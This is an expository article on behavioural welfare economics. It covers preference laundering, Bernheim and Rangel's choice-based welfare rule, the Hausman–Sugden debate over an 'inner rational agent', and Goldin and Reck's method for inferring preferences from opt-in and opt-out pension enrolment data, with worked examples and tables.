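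These problems arise because the analyst discards the record of which frame produced which choice. Suppose the analyst knows how many phones the shopper considered each time. When the shopper considers only one of two phones, the choice reveals which one they notice first. When they consider both, it reveals which one they prefer. Salant and Rubinstein show that the analyst can recover both orderings if the choices meet three conditions. One is that adding a phone the shopper would notice last doesn't change the choice, as long as the number of phones considered stays the same. The preference ordering is then V, which is identifiable because the analyst assumes that the bias disappears when the shopper considers everything.

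Infante and colleagues describe this approach as starting from underlying preferences and adding a psychological process that interferes with them. That is true of the shopper with limited attention, but the test for a single ranking uses only choices, and someone without underlying preferences can pass it. Salant and Rubinstein have reservations about treating a fitted ranking as a measure of well-being, which they regard as separate from choice.

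### Ranking options without true preferences

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a 2008 working paper published as a journal article in 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed to judge options by people's choices without asking what they truly prefer. They describe a decision as a generalised choice situation, (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is the ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is any feature of the decision that may affect what the person chooses but that a planner judging the outcome would ignore, such as a default or the time of the decision.

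It is not always obvious what belongs in d. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner chooses on the person's behalf. Anything that would stay the same, such as a car's colour, is part of the option, and anything that would change, such as the moment at which the person chooses, belongs in d. By this test, how hungry the employees in Read and van Leeuwen's study would be when they ate their snacks is part of the option, while how hungry they were when they chose belongs in d.

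The analyst first excludes suspect choice situations, in which the person misunderstands what the options are. People may overlook an option, forget what a choice leads to, or forecast its consequences badly. Bernheim and Rangel's example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right and do not want to be hit. In this framework, a mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that are not suspect. The analyst can identify suspect situations using evidence other than the choices themselves, such as a simple test of what the person knew.

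The analyst then applies one rule to the situations that remain. Write C(X, d) for whatever the person is willing to choose from X under condition d. Option x is better than y, written x P* y, only if the person never chooses y when both are available:

x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any remaining (X, d) where X contains both x and y

Suppose a football fan has two standing tickets for a match and is wondering whether to sell them. With his career on his mind, he would accept anything above €20. When he thinks about how much he would enjoy the match, he wants at least €30. On a third occasion he wrongly believes that the tickets are for seats, and holds out for €100. The analyst excludes the €100 because it is a valuation of tickets that he does not have. The other two valuations rest on no false belief, so both stay:

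| Offer for the tickets | Thinking about his career | Thinking about the match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | Keeps them | Keeps them | The tickets are better |
| €25 | Sells | Keeps them | No ranking |
| €40 | Sells | Sells | The money is better |

The tickets are therefore worth between €20 and €30 to him. A friend buying them for him would know they were worth the price at €10, but could not tell at €25. If the analyst had kept the €100, the range would have been €20 to €100. Excluding a situation can narrow the range or leave it unchanged, but cannot widen it.

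The rule leaves some pairs of options unranked, but it cannot rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. A person offered all three could then choose none of them: not a, because c is available; not b, because a is; and not c, because b is. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose one of the options, which may include walking away, so the circle is impossible. They also prove that no other rule ranks more options without sometimes treating as a mistake a choice that the analyst has accepted as a guide.

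The rule uses only what the person chooses in each situation and doesn't refer to V, so it works the same way for someone who consults a stable ranking, follows a rule of thumb or decides on the spot. If the homeowner counts losses double in one condition and once in another, and neither condition is suspect, the rule puts the boiler's value between −€250 and +€250 and does not rank buying it against leaving it. Bleichrodt and colleagues' procedure gives +€250. That figure is what the boiler is worth to the homeowner only if there is a u that stays the same while the framing changes. Without such a u, the formula still produces +€250, but the number does not describe a preference.

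If the fan has a laundered valuation V, it could be €40, which is above his range, because thinking about his career and thinking about the match might both lead him to undervalue the tickets. The range is therefore not an estimate of V with a margin of error. It is certain to contain V only if the biases in the remaining situations do not all distort his valuation in the same direction, and his choices cannot establish that. Some later writers avoid the problem by treating the range itself as the person's "fuzzy" preference.

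Bernheim later described the framework as defining welfare directly in terms of choice, not well-being or underlying objectives. Anyone who agrees with Hausman that preferences are only evidence of welfare will reject this definition. They could still use the ranking as evidence, since a choice that stays the same under every framing is at least not an effect of one particular framing.

Because the rule assumes so little, it often cannot rank two options. It ranks one above another only if the person *never* chooses the second when the first is available, so a single exception removes the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who always picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but walks away with nothing when there are thirty. The rule then cannot rank strawberry jam against nothing. They considered going by what the person usually chooses, but an analyst can multiply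 minor variations of a situation at will, so there is no natural way to count. The rare situation may also be the one in which the person thinks most clearly. Asking the person which of their own choices to trust does not help either, because the answer is another choice made under some condition. The rule works best for people who pick the same option under every framing, and later researchers used these consistent choosers to estimate what everyone else prefers.

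The rule can therefore never show that a change of framing is an improvement in itself. If a cafeteria moves the fruit to the front and customers switch from cake to fruit, they have chosen each when both were available, so neither ranks above the other. To conclude that the move helped them, the analyst would have to show that the old layout was suspect, perhaps because customers had not noticed the fruit.

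Infante and colleagues call the unrefined rule "rather unhelpful" and regard the exclusion of suspect situations as a way of purifying the data. They are right that the rule's usefulness depends mostly on these exclusions. An exclusion is easy to justify in the ticket example, because anyone can check whether the tickets are for seats. In the mug experiment, the analyst can't point to a misunderstanding, so must keep both valuations. For the typical student, the mug is then worth between $3.12 and $7.12, and the analyst would need a reason to trust one framing over the other to narrow that range.

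## Hausman's methods and the objection to them, 2016

An analyst who wants to narrow the range for the mug needs a reason to trust one framing over the other. Hausman thought that evidence about the person choosing could sometimes provide one. He made his suggestions in a comment on Infante and colleagues' critique of laundering, which they call preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’*. All three papers appeared in the same 2016 issue of the *Journal of Economic Methodology*. "Econ" is a joking term used by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the perfectly rational people of economics textbooks, whom they contrast with ordinary Humans.

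### What Hausman proposed

In his 2012 book, Hausman discussed when economists should launder preferences. He listed flaws that make a preference a doubtful guide to welfare, including overconfidence, inattention, short-sightedness, conformity, weakness of will and status quo bias. Where these flaws are present, he advised economists to take steps "to purify people's preferences of mistake and distortion", so that preferences can serve as evidence in more cases.

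Infante and colleagues find two suggestions for identifying laundered preferences in Hausman's 2016 comment. One is to run experiments that present the alternatives "without bias", and the other is to consult what the person cares about and regrets. Hausman also held that a person's laundered preferences can be established for some choices. In *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (2022), he still argues for using preferences cautiously as indicators of well-being.

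Nobody can tell just by looking whether a choice is free of bias or ignorance, so following these suggestions requires comparisons. The analyst can show one person the same options under several framings, or compare the choices that person makes when they have more or less background knowledge or are more or less able to think clearly.

| Method | What it needs | If the results agree | If they differ |
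|---|---|---|---|
| Compare framings | Several framings of the same choice; a competent, informed person; stable preferences between trials | None of the differences between the framings decided the choice | Framing matters, but either choice could be the distorted one |
| Compare knowledge and ability | The same options and framing; a separate measure of knowledge or ability; stable preferences between trials | The missing knowledge or ability did not decide the choice | It did, which favours the better-informed choice |
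| Present options without bias | A way to recognise an unbiased setting before seeing what people choose in it | Settings that look unbiased support the same answer | At least one is biased, or there is no settled preference |
| Consult regrets and aims | Aims the person holds in every setting; regret about the choice, not just about bad luck | The choice fits what the person cares about | The choice may be a mistake, unless the aims shift too |

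Some of these conditions are hard to satisfy together. If the analyst repeats a question after five minutes, the person's preferences have had little time to change, but the person may remember the first answer and repeat it to look consistent. If the analyst waits a month, the memory fades, but the preference may have changed.

The second method needs a separate measure of knowledge or ability because the comparison would otherwise be circular. If an analyst counts people as competent when they pick the healthy lunch, competent people will prefer the healthy lunch by definition, and the analyst will learn nothing. A quiz, or a record of how long someone has been awake, avoids this problem.

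### Two travellers

Suppose Nadia has to get to another city and can take a night train or a morning flight at the same price. The booking website lists one of them first. An analyst records what she picks in a hurry, knowing only the departure times, and what she picks with plenty of time and full details of the transfers, luggage rules and beds. Tomas faces the same choices.

| | Train listed first | Flight listed first |
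|---|---|---|
| Nadia, hurried, few details | Train | Flight |
| Nadia, unhurried, full details | Train | Train |
| Tomas, hurried, few details | Flight | Flight |
| Tomas, unhurried, full details | Train | Flight |

Nadia's comparisons agree. In a hurry, she takes whatever is at the top of the list. With time and information, she takes the train wherever it is listed. The better conditions have therefore moved her towards the train and stopped the list order from affecting her choice. The analyst has fair grounds for saying that her laundered preference is for the train.

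Her most informative choice is the train when the flight was listed first. If being listed first never counts against an option, the order can only have helped the flight, yet she took the train, so V(train) must be greater than V(flight). This conclusion also depends on there being no other bias. If both versions of the website carried a flattering photograph of the train, the comparison would not reveal its effect, because the analyst never varied it.

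Comparisons of Tomas's choices give conflicting results. When he is in a hurry, he takes the flight regardless of the order in which the options are listed, so a comparison of framings would count him as a consistent chooser who prefers to fly. But he makes those choices without knowing about the transfers. Once he knows about them, he takes whichever option is listed first. His better-informed choices deserve more weight, and they give no ranking of the options.

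Perhaps Tomas now finds the two options so nearly equal that anything will tip him, and it hardly matters which he takes. Or perhaps the details gave him more things to weigh, such as a night's sleep against an extra morning at home, and he has no settled way of weighing them. The analyst could take €5 off the price of the train and try again. If Tomas then chooses the train under both list orders, near-equality is a good explanation. If the order still decides his choice, the question remains open, because the top position might influence him more than €5 does. Learning the details removed the only consistent pattern in Tomas's choices, although more knowledge is supposed to reveal a person's laundered preference.

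### Joe at the mirror

Hausman's use of regrets concerns Joe, a man Infante and colleagues introduced in their critique. Joe eats in a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is prominently displayed, an example from Sunstein and Thaler. He takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front.

In Hausman's version, Joe cares generally about his health and appearance, and he deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman infers that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and that Joe has a laundered preference for fruit. In his view, this inference requires only ordinary facts about Joe's psychology and the fact that too much sugar is bad for him, not a consistent reasoner hidden inside Joe who weighs every consideration and reaches a verdict. Joe himself can also accept or dispute the inference about what matters most to him.

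Infante and colleagues object that the word "binges" already implies that eating the cake is a lapse, and they retell the story without it. Their Joe always says that health and appearance matter a lot, and always says that small pleasures matter too, such as a creamy cake when he is hungry. He admires people who stick to their resolutions but thinks it is possible to be a slave to them. At the counter, hungry and with the cake in front of him, he weighs all this and takes the cake. Later, no longer hungry, he notices his waistline in a mirror and deeply regrets his choice.

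Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might also have regretted the fruit if he had reached the counter with too little money for the cake and had to settle for the cheaper option. Each regret depends on the setting in which he feels it. An analyst who counts only the regret at the mirror as reasoned must already have decided that Joe judges better there.

Asking Joe which setting shows him as he really is would not settle the matter, because if his view of what matters changes between the counter and the mirror, his answer to that question may change too. A prominent behavioural economist had privately suggested that analysts should ask people this question. Infante and colleagues conclude that when Hausman appeals to what "the agent" would affirm, he must mean a Joe who can reason about his own good without being affected by the setting, rather than the real Joe, whose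 answers vary.

The two stories describe Joe differently, and someone could find out which is true of him. If he says with the cake in his hand that he would rather not be eating it, his judgements at the counter and at the mirror agree. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden finds it implausible that people generally hold a preference at the moment they act against it, but he makes an exception for failures of self-control like this one. In the original critique, he and his co-authors similarly grant that it may be reasonable to picture a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit as having two systems in conflict.

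Regret is therefore better evidence of Joe's preferences the more settings it persists in, and a single regret in front of a mirror is weak evidence. Testing regret across settings preserves part of Hausman's proposal, but the method then compares framings again, using what Joe says about his choices instead of the choices themselves. It also doesn't help in the retold story, where Joe likes his life best with some cake in it and has no fixed opinion about how much.

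### Looking for an unbiased setting

The other suggestion, to elicit choices in a setting without bias, faces the problem of preference reversals. Slovic and Lichtenstein found gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Infante and colleagues point out that neither choosing nor pricing is obviously biased. The two seem to involve different mental operations, and the psychology of those operations does not establish which one, if either, shows the person's true preference. Hausman had written about the problem in some detail in a 1992 book.

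Everyday settings have the same problem. A cafeteria has to put something at the front. An employer can remove the default from a pension form and make every employee tick a box, but one of the boxes still comes first. The analyst can remove a particular bias, for instance by shuffling the order of the boxes for each employee. But shuffling only spreads the effect of order evenly across a group, and each employee still sees only one order.

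When choosing and pricing favour the same bet, an analyst does not need an unbiased setting, because it makes no difference which procedure is the better guide. An unbiased setting is needed only when the procedures disagree, and the proposal fails in those cases.

### The inner rational agent

The critique by Infante and colleagues covers a much wider programme than Hausman's. Sunstein and Thaler want governments and firms to arrange choices so as to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". People's actual choices cannot be the standard, because they shift with the arrangement. Sunstein and Thaler instead use what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This works only if those hypothetical choices do not also shift with the arrangement. Otherwise the cafeteria manager still has no way to decide where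 to put the cake. Infante and colleagues object that Sunstein and Thaler rely on this assumption without defending it.

Infante and colleagues say that laundering assumes an inner rational agent. They picture a person as a consistent reasoner trapped in a psychological shell. Faults in the shell give the reasoner poor information, distort its calculations and interfere with carrying out its decisions, and laundering is an attempt to see through the shell. By an inner rational agent they mean only a capacity, supposedly present in everyone, to reach context-independent judgements by reasoning without error. They do not accuse anyone of believing that people are really built like the picture.

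Hausman took the criticisms from Infante and colleagues to be largely the familiar claims that evidence about laundered preferences is hard to get and that a government that acts on such preferences may fail to respect people's own decisions. Infante and colleagues insist that their objection is more basic, because they see no general reason to expect context-independent laundered preferences to exist at all.

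Part of their case is that shoppers' choices can be explained just as well without treating one distribution of attention as correct and the rest as errors. When a product's price is displayed prominently, shoppers pay more attention to it and give it more weight. The same account covers what they buy under every display. Yet some economic models do add a correct distribution. In a model by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, a rational consumer gives each feature of a product a constant weight, while real consumers give too much weight to whatever stands out. An analyst with enough data can calculate the constant weights, but the claim that they represent what the shopper truly values is an assumption of the model, not a finding from the data.

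This point alone proves little. The same mental processes may explain a child's correct and incorrect sums, but anyone can still identify the errors by checking the sums against the rules of arithmetic. Infante and colleagues next complain that behavioural economists have no comparable rules for choices. These economists define error as a departure from correct reasoning and list the things that impair it, but they do not describe the reasoning. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, find a similar gap in research on recommender systems, where most work lacks an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare.

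The standard theory of choice cannot fill the gap, because it lists conditions that preferences should meet but does not explain how anyone comes to have preferences that meet them. The popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2 does not help either. On the usual account, System 2 evolved later and mainly helps when System 1 gets into difficulty. Infante and colleagues see no reason to assume that System 2 could produce consistent preferences by itself.

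The formula of Bleichrodt and colleagues can easily lead an analyst to find an error that nobody made, because it treats uneven weighting of probabilities as a bias to correct, as though people had the probabilities wrong. Someone who has just read that a gamble carries a 1% chance of winning nothing will, if asked, put the chance at 1%, even if they choose *as if* they believed otherwise. Hausman also rejected the formula as "question-begging", but his critics think that his own two suggestions are at least as open to that charge.

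### When good reasoning runs out

Even a full description of correct reasoning might not let the analyst launder a person's preferences, because such reasoning might not determine which option to prefer. To show this, Infante and colleagues invent a being called SuperReasoner. Sunstein and Thaler had joked that economists expect people to think like Einstein, remember as much as IBM's Big Blue and have the willpower of Gandhi. SuperReasoner has all these abilities, and his memory also holds every fact in every publication and database. In all other respects, including his feelings, he is the same as Joe. Infante and colleagues ask whether he would take the cake more often when it is at the front.

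The economist Michael Bacharach would have allowed Joe to treat "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different things, because decision theory has no rule for deciding when two things count as the same. Infante and colleagues accept that this argument carries less weight against Hausman. In his account, a sound reasoner can recognise that a cake's position has no bearing on whether it is the better option, so SuperReasoner cannot judge the cake better just because it is at the front.

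But he may be unable to judge either one better. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct rule for trading one against the other. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a rule must exist. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front. If he follows this feeling, he breaks no principle of reasoning, and his choices depend on the display just as Joe's do. More information or intelligence would not remove the dependence, since he already has as much of both as anyone could want.

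In his own book, Hausman argues that sound reasoning rules out preferences that run in a circle or vary with things that ought to be irrelevant, but that it does not always have to produce a complete ranking. He calls completeness "a boundary condition on rational choice", meaning that preferences must be complete to determine every choice. If rationality also required a person to fill the gaps, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference between cake and fruit, arbitrarily if need be. An analyst could not find out which preference he had made up, and it would be odd to say that ordinary Joe had held it all along.

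Another reply is that people with inconsistent choices are making a mistake by their own standards, because a trader could leave them poorer through a series of swaps. Infante and colleagues answer with the example of a person who always refuses to swap. Nobody can exploit this person, but because they keep whatever they start with, no single ranking of the options fits their choices.

The statistician Leonard Savage left a record of what it is like to fill such a gap. On first meeting the Allais paradox he made the usual pair of choices, taking the safer gamble in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, which broke the rules of his own theory. He then rewrote all four gambles as prizes in a lottery with a hundred tickets:

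| Ticket drawn | First pair, safer | First pair, riskier | Second pair, safer | Second pair, riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so he decided to ignore them. Tickets 1 to 11 offer the same choice in both pairs, so both decisions came down to whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would not, so he switched to the safer gamble in the second pair and felt that he had "corrected an error".

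According to Infante and colleagues, Savage asked himself a third question and used the answer to overrule his answer to one of the other two. They see nothing wrong with that. But he trusted the third answer because he felt surer of it, and someone else might follow the same steps and settle on the riskier gambles. Savage's reflection gave him consistent preferences that he could live with, but it is not evidence that he held them before he reflected, or that another person who makes the usual choices holds them now.

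Hausman thought it misleading to dwell on this example, because some theories of rational choice defend Savage's original preferences. His complaint is fair, since theorists dispute whether the usual choices are a mistake, whereas almost everyone agrees that a cake's position on a counter is no reason to eat it. But the complaint does not answer the case of SuperReasoner, who accepts that the position is irrelevant and still has no other reason to choose either way.

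The SuperReasoner example shows that good reasoning could fail to settle a choice, but not how often this happens. The details of the journey were enough to settle Nadia's choice. Tomas looks much more like SuperReasoner. If most people are like Nadia, Hausman's comparisons will often yield a stable answer, and the objection will apply only to some close or difficult choices.

### Which objections Hausman's reply meets

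The reply is strongest against the claim that laundering needs something hidden inside the person. It can be true that a man would choose fruit if he reasoned well, even if no part of his mind has already reached that conclusion. Fumagalli (2022) supports Hausman here, arguing in *Preferences versus opportunities* that economists can specify, without positing an inner agent, the conditions under which people plausibly have informed preferences. He also thinks it is too strict to require that one psychological process produce all consistent preferences, because different processes may produce them in different settings.

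This answers a demand for a mechanism, but not the doubt about whether people have consistent underlying preferences to find. The question of what Joe would prefer if he reasoned well has a definite answer only if reasoning well would lead him to one set of preferences. Fumagalli accepts that someone's preferences can be too widely inconsistent to reconstruct, but holds that people are rarely that inconsistent. Hausman was less confident by 2022, when he conceded in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that Sunstein and Thaler's position does commit them to an inner rational agent.

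It is less clear whether Hausman's own views had ever committed him to one. Part of the case against him rests on a 2010 article he wrote with Welch. They argued that some nudges, such as setting a default, reduce people's control over their own evaluations and choices in a way that rational persuasion does not. Infante and colleagues ask who has this control, and answer that it must be a reasoner whom only good arguments can move. They read too much into the article. An advertiser who plays on a customer's fear of missing out bypasses the customer's reasoning, even if the customer has no complete and consistent set of preferences.

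Infante and colleagues had also asked why anybody who believes in an objective standard of welfare would take the roundabout route through laundered preferences. Hausman has a good answer, which is that laundered preferences are useful evidence of what is good for people, and his evidential account needs no more than that.

Hausman's approach is also safe when a mistake is about a plain fact. Sugden discusses Bernheim's example of Norma, who chooses between a yellow box of pears and a red box of apples. Someone has told her what is in them, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box, thinking it contains bananas. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the red one. Sugden accepts that it may be unobjectionable to call the red box better for her. Both of Hausman's comparisons would work well here, since the analyst can open the boxes and ask her again.

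Hausman's reply does not settle cases where people know the facts but must weigh one good thing against another. An analyst may look for something more fixed beneath the choices, such as the person's basic interests, and treat those as the starting point for correct reasoning. Sugden answers that "context-dependence goes all the way down". What a person takes to matter in life may shift with the setting as much as their taste for cake does. He cites research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people exaggerate the importance of whatever part of their life they are thinking about.

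Sugden's hardest example combines two framings of a question with a test of knowledge. Suppose Norma has to put a present value on an investment of €100 for ten years. In one version of the question she is told that it will pay out €200, and in the other that it earns 7.2% a year with returns reinvested, which comes to almost exactly the same sum. An experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and a colleague used matched questions of this kind. If Norma gives two different values and the test shows that she does not understand compound interest, the researchers treat her answer to the first version as correct.

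Sugden disagrees. A final sum and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same investment, and firms that sell investments use both. A textbook investor would work out the final sum and then discount it for the wait, so an analyst could check the first step and leave the second to the investor. Norma, who has no training in finance, probably doesn't reason this way. Because she doesn't understand compound interest, she cannot convert one description into the other, but Sugden argues that this does not show which of her two answers is a mistake.

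The researchers have the stronger argument on one point. Norma will eventually spend €200, and if she cannot convert 7.2% a year into a sum of money, she does not know what she is being offered, just as she did not know what was in the yellow box. That is a good reason to distrust her answer to the second version, but it does not show that her answer to the first is correct. She may overvalue €200 because it is twice what went in, or undervalue it because ten years sounds like a long time. To find out, an analyst would have to describe the same payout in several other ways and see whether her answer changed.

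## Tests that compare framings, 2015 to 2022

An analyst can put one question to Norma in several wordings, but most records of real choices show each person choosing only once. A new employee fills in whatever pension form the employer is using, and the records don't show what that employee would have done with a different form. They often include other employees who got the different form, though. Jacob Goldin, a legal scholar, and Daniel Reck, an economist, worked out what an analyst can learn by comparing the two groups.

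*Which Way To Nudge?* (Goldin 2015) uses car insurance to illustrate the problem. In the 1990s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania each had to decide which of two policies drivers would get unless they asked for the other. New Jersey chose a cheaper policy that limits the driver's right to sue, and Pennsylvania chose the one with the full right to sue. Some drivers would buy the same policy in either state. Others keep whichever policy is the default, and only their insurance depends on the state's decision. A state that wants to base the default on drivers' preferences therefore needs to know what this second group prefers. It can't infer that from their choices, which change with the default. The majority's choice is also a poor guide, because many of those drivers would choose the same policy under either default.

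Goldin grants that officials can sometimes manage without this knowledge. If experts are right that people save too little for retirement, a default that raises saving is an improvement. But there is no similar reason to think most drivers are better off with one policy than the other.

### Four assumptions

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, consider a choice between two options under two framings. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the article in 2020. Their main application is a pension plan that new employees either have to sign up for (opt-in) or belong to unless they leave (opt-out). The method needs four assumptions:

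- The framing does not alter the options.
- Which framing people get is unrelated to how they would choose under either one. Assigning people at random guarantees this.
- The framing pushes everyone the same way or not at all. No employee would enrol under opt-in but leave under opt-out.
- Consistent choosers, who would pick the same option under both framings, prefer the option they pick.

The last assumption lets the analyst infer preferences from choices, by the same reasoning as for Nadia, who took the train even when the website listed the flight first. If opt-in can only discourage enrolment, someone who enrols anyway must prefer to enrol, and if opt-out can only encourage it, someone who opts out anyway must prefer not to. The analyst needs to know which way each default influences people, but not how strongly, whereas the formula of Bleichrodt and colleagues required an estimate of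 how heavily people weigh losses.

### Working from two enrolment rates

Suppose a firm gives each new employee either an opt-in or an opt-out form at random. Enrolment is 30% with the opt-in form and 80% with the opt-out form.

The 30% of employees who enrol under opt-in would also enrol under opt-out, because making enrolment the default puts nobody off enrolling. By the same reasoning, the 20% who leave under opt-out would not sign up under opt-in. The remaining 50% follow the default. The 30% and 20% come from different groups of employees, but random assignment makes each group a fair sample of the whole workforce.

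In general, let Y0 be the share of people who choose option A when the framing discourages it, and Y1 the share who choose it when the framing favours it. Then Y0 always choose A, and 1 − Y1 never do. Adding these gives the share of consistent choosers:

share of consistent choosers = Y0 + 1 − Y1

Since consistent choosers prefer what they choose, the share of them who prefer A is:

Y0 / (Y0 + 1 − Y1)

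At the invented firm, half the employees are consistent (0.3 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.5), and 60% of those prefer to enrol (0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6). The method gives no figure for the other half, who follow the default. The share of all employees who prefer to enrol could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if none of the default-followers do, to 80%, if all of them do.

The range depends heavily on the assumption that nobody chooses the opposite of the default, as some people might if they distrust whatever their employer sets. Such people could make up as much as 20% of employees at this firm, because 20% leave under opt-out. If they did, only 10% of employees would always enrol and nobody would always stay out. Without the assumption, the share who prefer to enrol could be anything from 10% to 100%.

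When some people choose against the framing, an option can win a majority under both framings even though most people prefer the alternative. Suppose 55% of people choose A when the framing discourages it and 60% when the framing favours it. These figures would result if 15% always chose A, 45% followed the framing and 40% defied it. The 85% who were inconsistent might all prefer the alternative.

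### One firm's pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied the method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm, using data from an earlier study by Madrian and Shea. Until April 1998, new employees joined the pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically, with contributions of 3% of salary, unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. By the formulas above, 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

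The assumptions look reasonable here, though none is certain. The firm did not assign the forms at random, but the people it hired before and after the change were similar in pay, age, sex and race. The default might have changed what employees preferred if they had treated it as advice, but those hired earlier did not move their own contributions to the 3% rate the firm had set for newcomers. Enrolment was higher under opt-out in every group Goldin and Reck examined. A fall in any group would have shown that some employees were contrary, but a rise does not rule that out.

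To say anything more precise about the whole workforce, the analyst has to estimate what the default-followers prefer. Goldin and Reck treat this as a problem of selection, like judging a whole city by the people who answer a survey. They show how the estimates change with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Default-followers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| The first, second and fourth, so some employees may be contrary | Anything | 35.0% to 100% |
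| All four | Anything | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and default-followers are no keener to enrol than consistent choosers | 0% to 77.7% | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and default-followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| All four, and people override the default only when enough is at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. Default-followers were more often low earners, so they were probably less keen on the plan than consistent choosers were.

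The last two rows of the table use the same data and differ only in what they assume about why people follow defaults. If they do so out of general habit, comparing employees with similar characteristics may be good enough. If people override a default only when they would gain enough to justify the trouble, default-followers are mostly those who don't care much either way, and their preferences may be more evenly split. Under this second assumption, 56.1% of default-followers prefer to enrol, with a standard error of 4.7 points, so the data do not clearly show that a majority do. Goldin argues that the default should depend on the preferences of these employees, whose choices are affected by the form, but the method's result for them is much less certain than its firm result for consistent choosers.

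A further experiment could help. The firm could give a random half of employees a simpler form, so that fewer of them followed the default. Goldin and Reck call this a decision quality instrument, meaning something that changes how easily a framing sways people but not what they prefer. They illustrate it with invented figures for customers deciding whether a company may use their data:

| | Ordinary conditions | Conditions that weaken the default |
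|---|---|---|
| Agree under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Agree under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer to agree | 53% | 47% |

Weakening the default makes another 20% of customers choose consistently. The share who always agree rises only from 40% to 45%, so just a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer to agree. These customers, whom the stronger default had swayed, were less willing to share their data than those who were already consistent. The possible range for the share of all customers who prefer to agree also narrows, from between 40% and 65% to between 45% and 50%.

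The instrument works only if it doesn't change people's preferences. A shorter form probably doesn't, but one that also explains how the company uses the data might. Other researchers avoid the need for an instrument by using experts' choices as a guide to everyone else's, but they have to know in advance who the experts are.

Following a default is weak evidence that a person has no preference. Default-followers may have none, and anyone who agrees with Slovic that people often build their preferences on the spot could use only the figure for consistent choosers. But in their online appendix, Goldin and Reck describe people who are unsure what they stand to gain. For example, an employee whose firm enrols her automatically may suspect that the plan is wrong for her, study it, find that it suits her and stay. With an opt-in form, the same suspicion would have kept her from looking at the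 plan, and she would not have enrolled. The method classes her as a default-follower, even though she considered one of her two choices carefully. In enrolment records, she looks the same as a colleague who never read about the plan.

### Biases that both framings share

The fourth assumption fails if something other than the default distorts people's choices under both forms. Suppose that enrolling is worth $300 more to an employee than not enrolling, but wanting the money now makes enrolling seem worth $500 less, and the default adds or subtracts another $100. Enrolling then seems worth −$300 under opt-in and −$100 under opt-out, so the employee refuses both times. The method counts this employee as a consistent chooser who prefers not to enrol, although the laundered preference is for enrolling.

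Something like this may have happened at the firm. Goldin and Reck estimate that, among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of the consistent choosers preferred not to enrol. These employees may have been especially drawn to having money now. But they may also have expected to leave soon, and employees who left within two years lost the money the firm had added to their contributions.

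Goldin and Reck examined the second explanation by comparing employees grouped by pay, age and sex. In groups that seemed keener to enrol, employees more often stayed for two years, and the relationship was very close. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect something employees had reason to care about. It doesn't rule out a shared bias, because people who often change jobs may also be more impatient, and the comparison is between groups, not individuals.

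Goldin and Reck accept that their method removes only the framing effect it observes. They propose varying the other suspected influence too. An employer could ask some employees about contributions starting now and others about contributions starting next year, using both forms with each group. If many more people agree to the later start, the appeal of immediate money was affecting choices under both forms. The analyst must still decide whether the patient or the impatient choice is the better guide, because enrolment rates don't settle that question.

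Each test of this kind makes the remaining agreement more convincing, but it leaves fewer consistent choosers to learn from and works only for biases that someone has thought of. How much the objection matters therefore depends on the case. Opt-in and opt-out defaults push employees in opposite directions, so if an employee makes the same choice under both, that is strong evidence that the default did not decide it. But it is no evidence about whether the choice rests on a false belief that the employee holds under both defaults.

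### Identifying a better framing

In *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (2015, final version 2018), Benkert and Netzer study one person instead of a population. They suppose that an analyst can watch this person choose under as many framings as necessary, and has a model of how preferences and framings combine to produce choices. They also assume that for every preference the person might have, some framing doesn't distort it. They prove that enough observations will identify the best framing if and only if enough observations would identify the person's preference.

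Whether this is possible depends on how the person chooses. For example, a booking site might show two of hotels A, B, C and D on its first page and the other two on its second. A traveller looks at the second page only if both hotels on the first are full, and always picks their favourite available hotel on the page. With A and B on the first page, the analyst sees the traveller choose A over B and, when both are full, C over D. With A and D on the first page, the traveller chooses A over D and, when both are full, C over B. The traveller prefers both A and C to B and D, so the site should put A and C on the first page. The analyst has found the best framing after trying two, without knowing whether the traveller prefers A or C.

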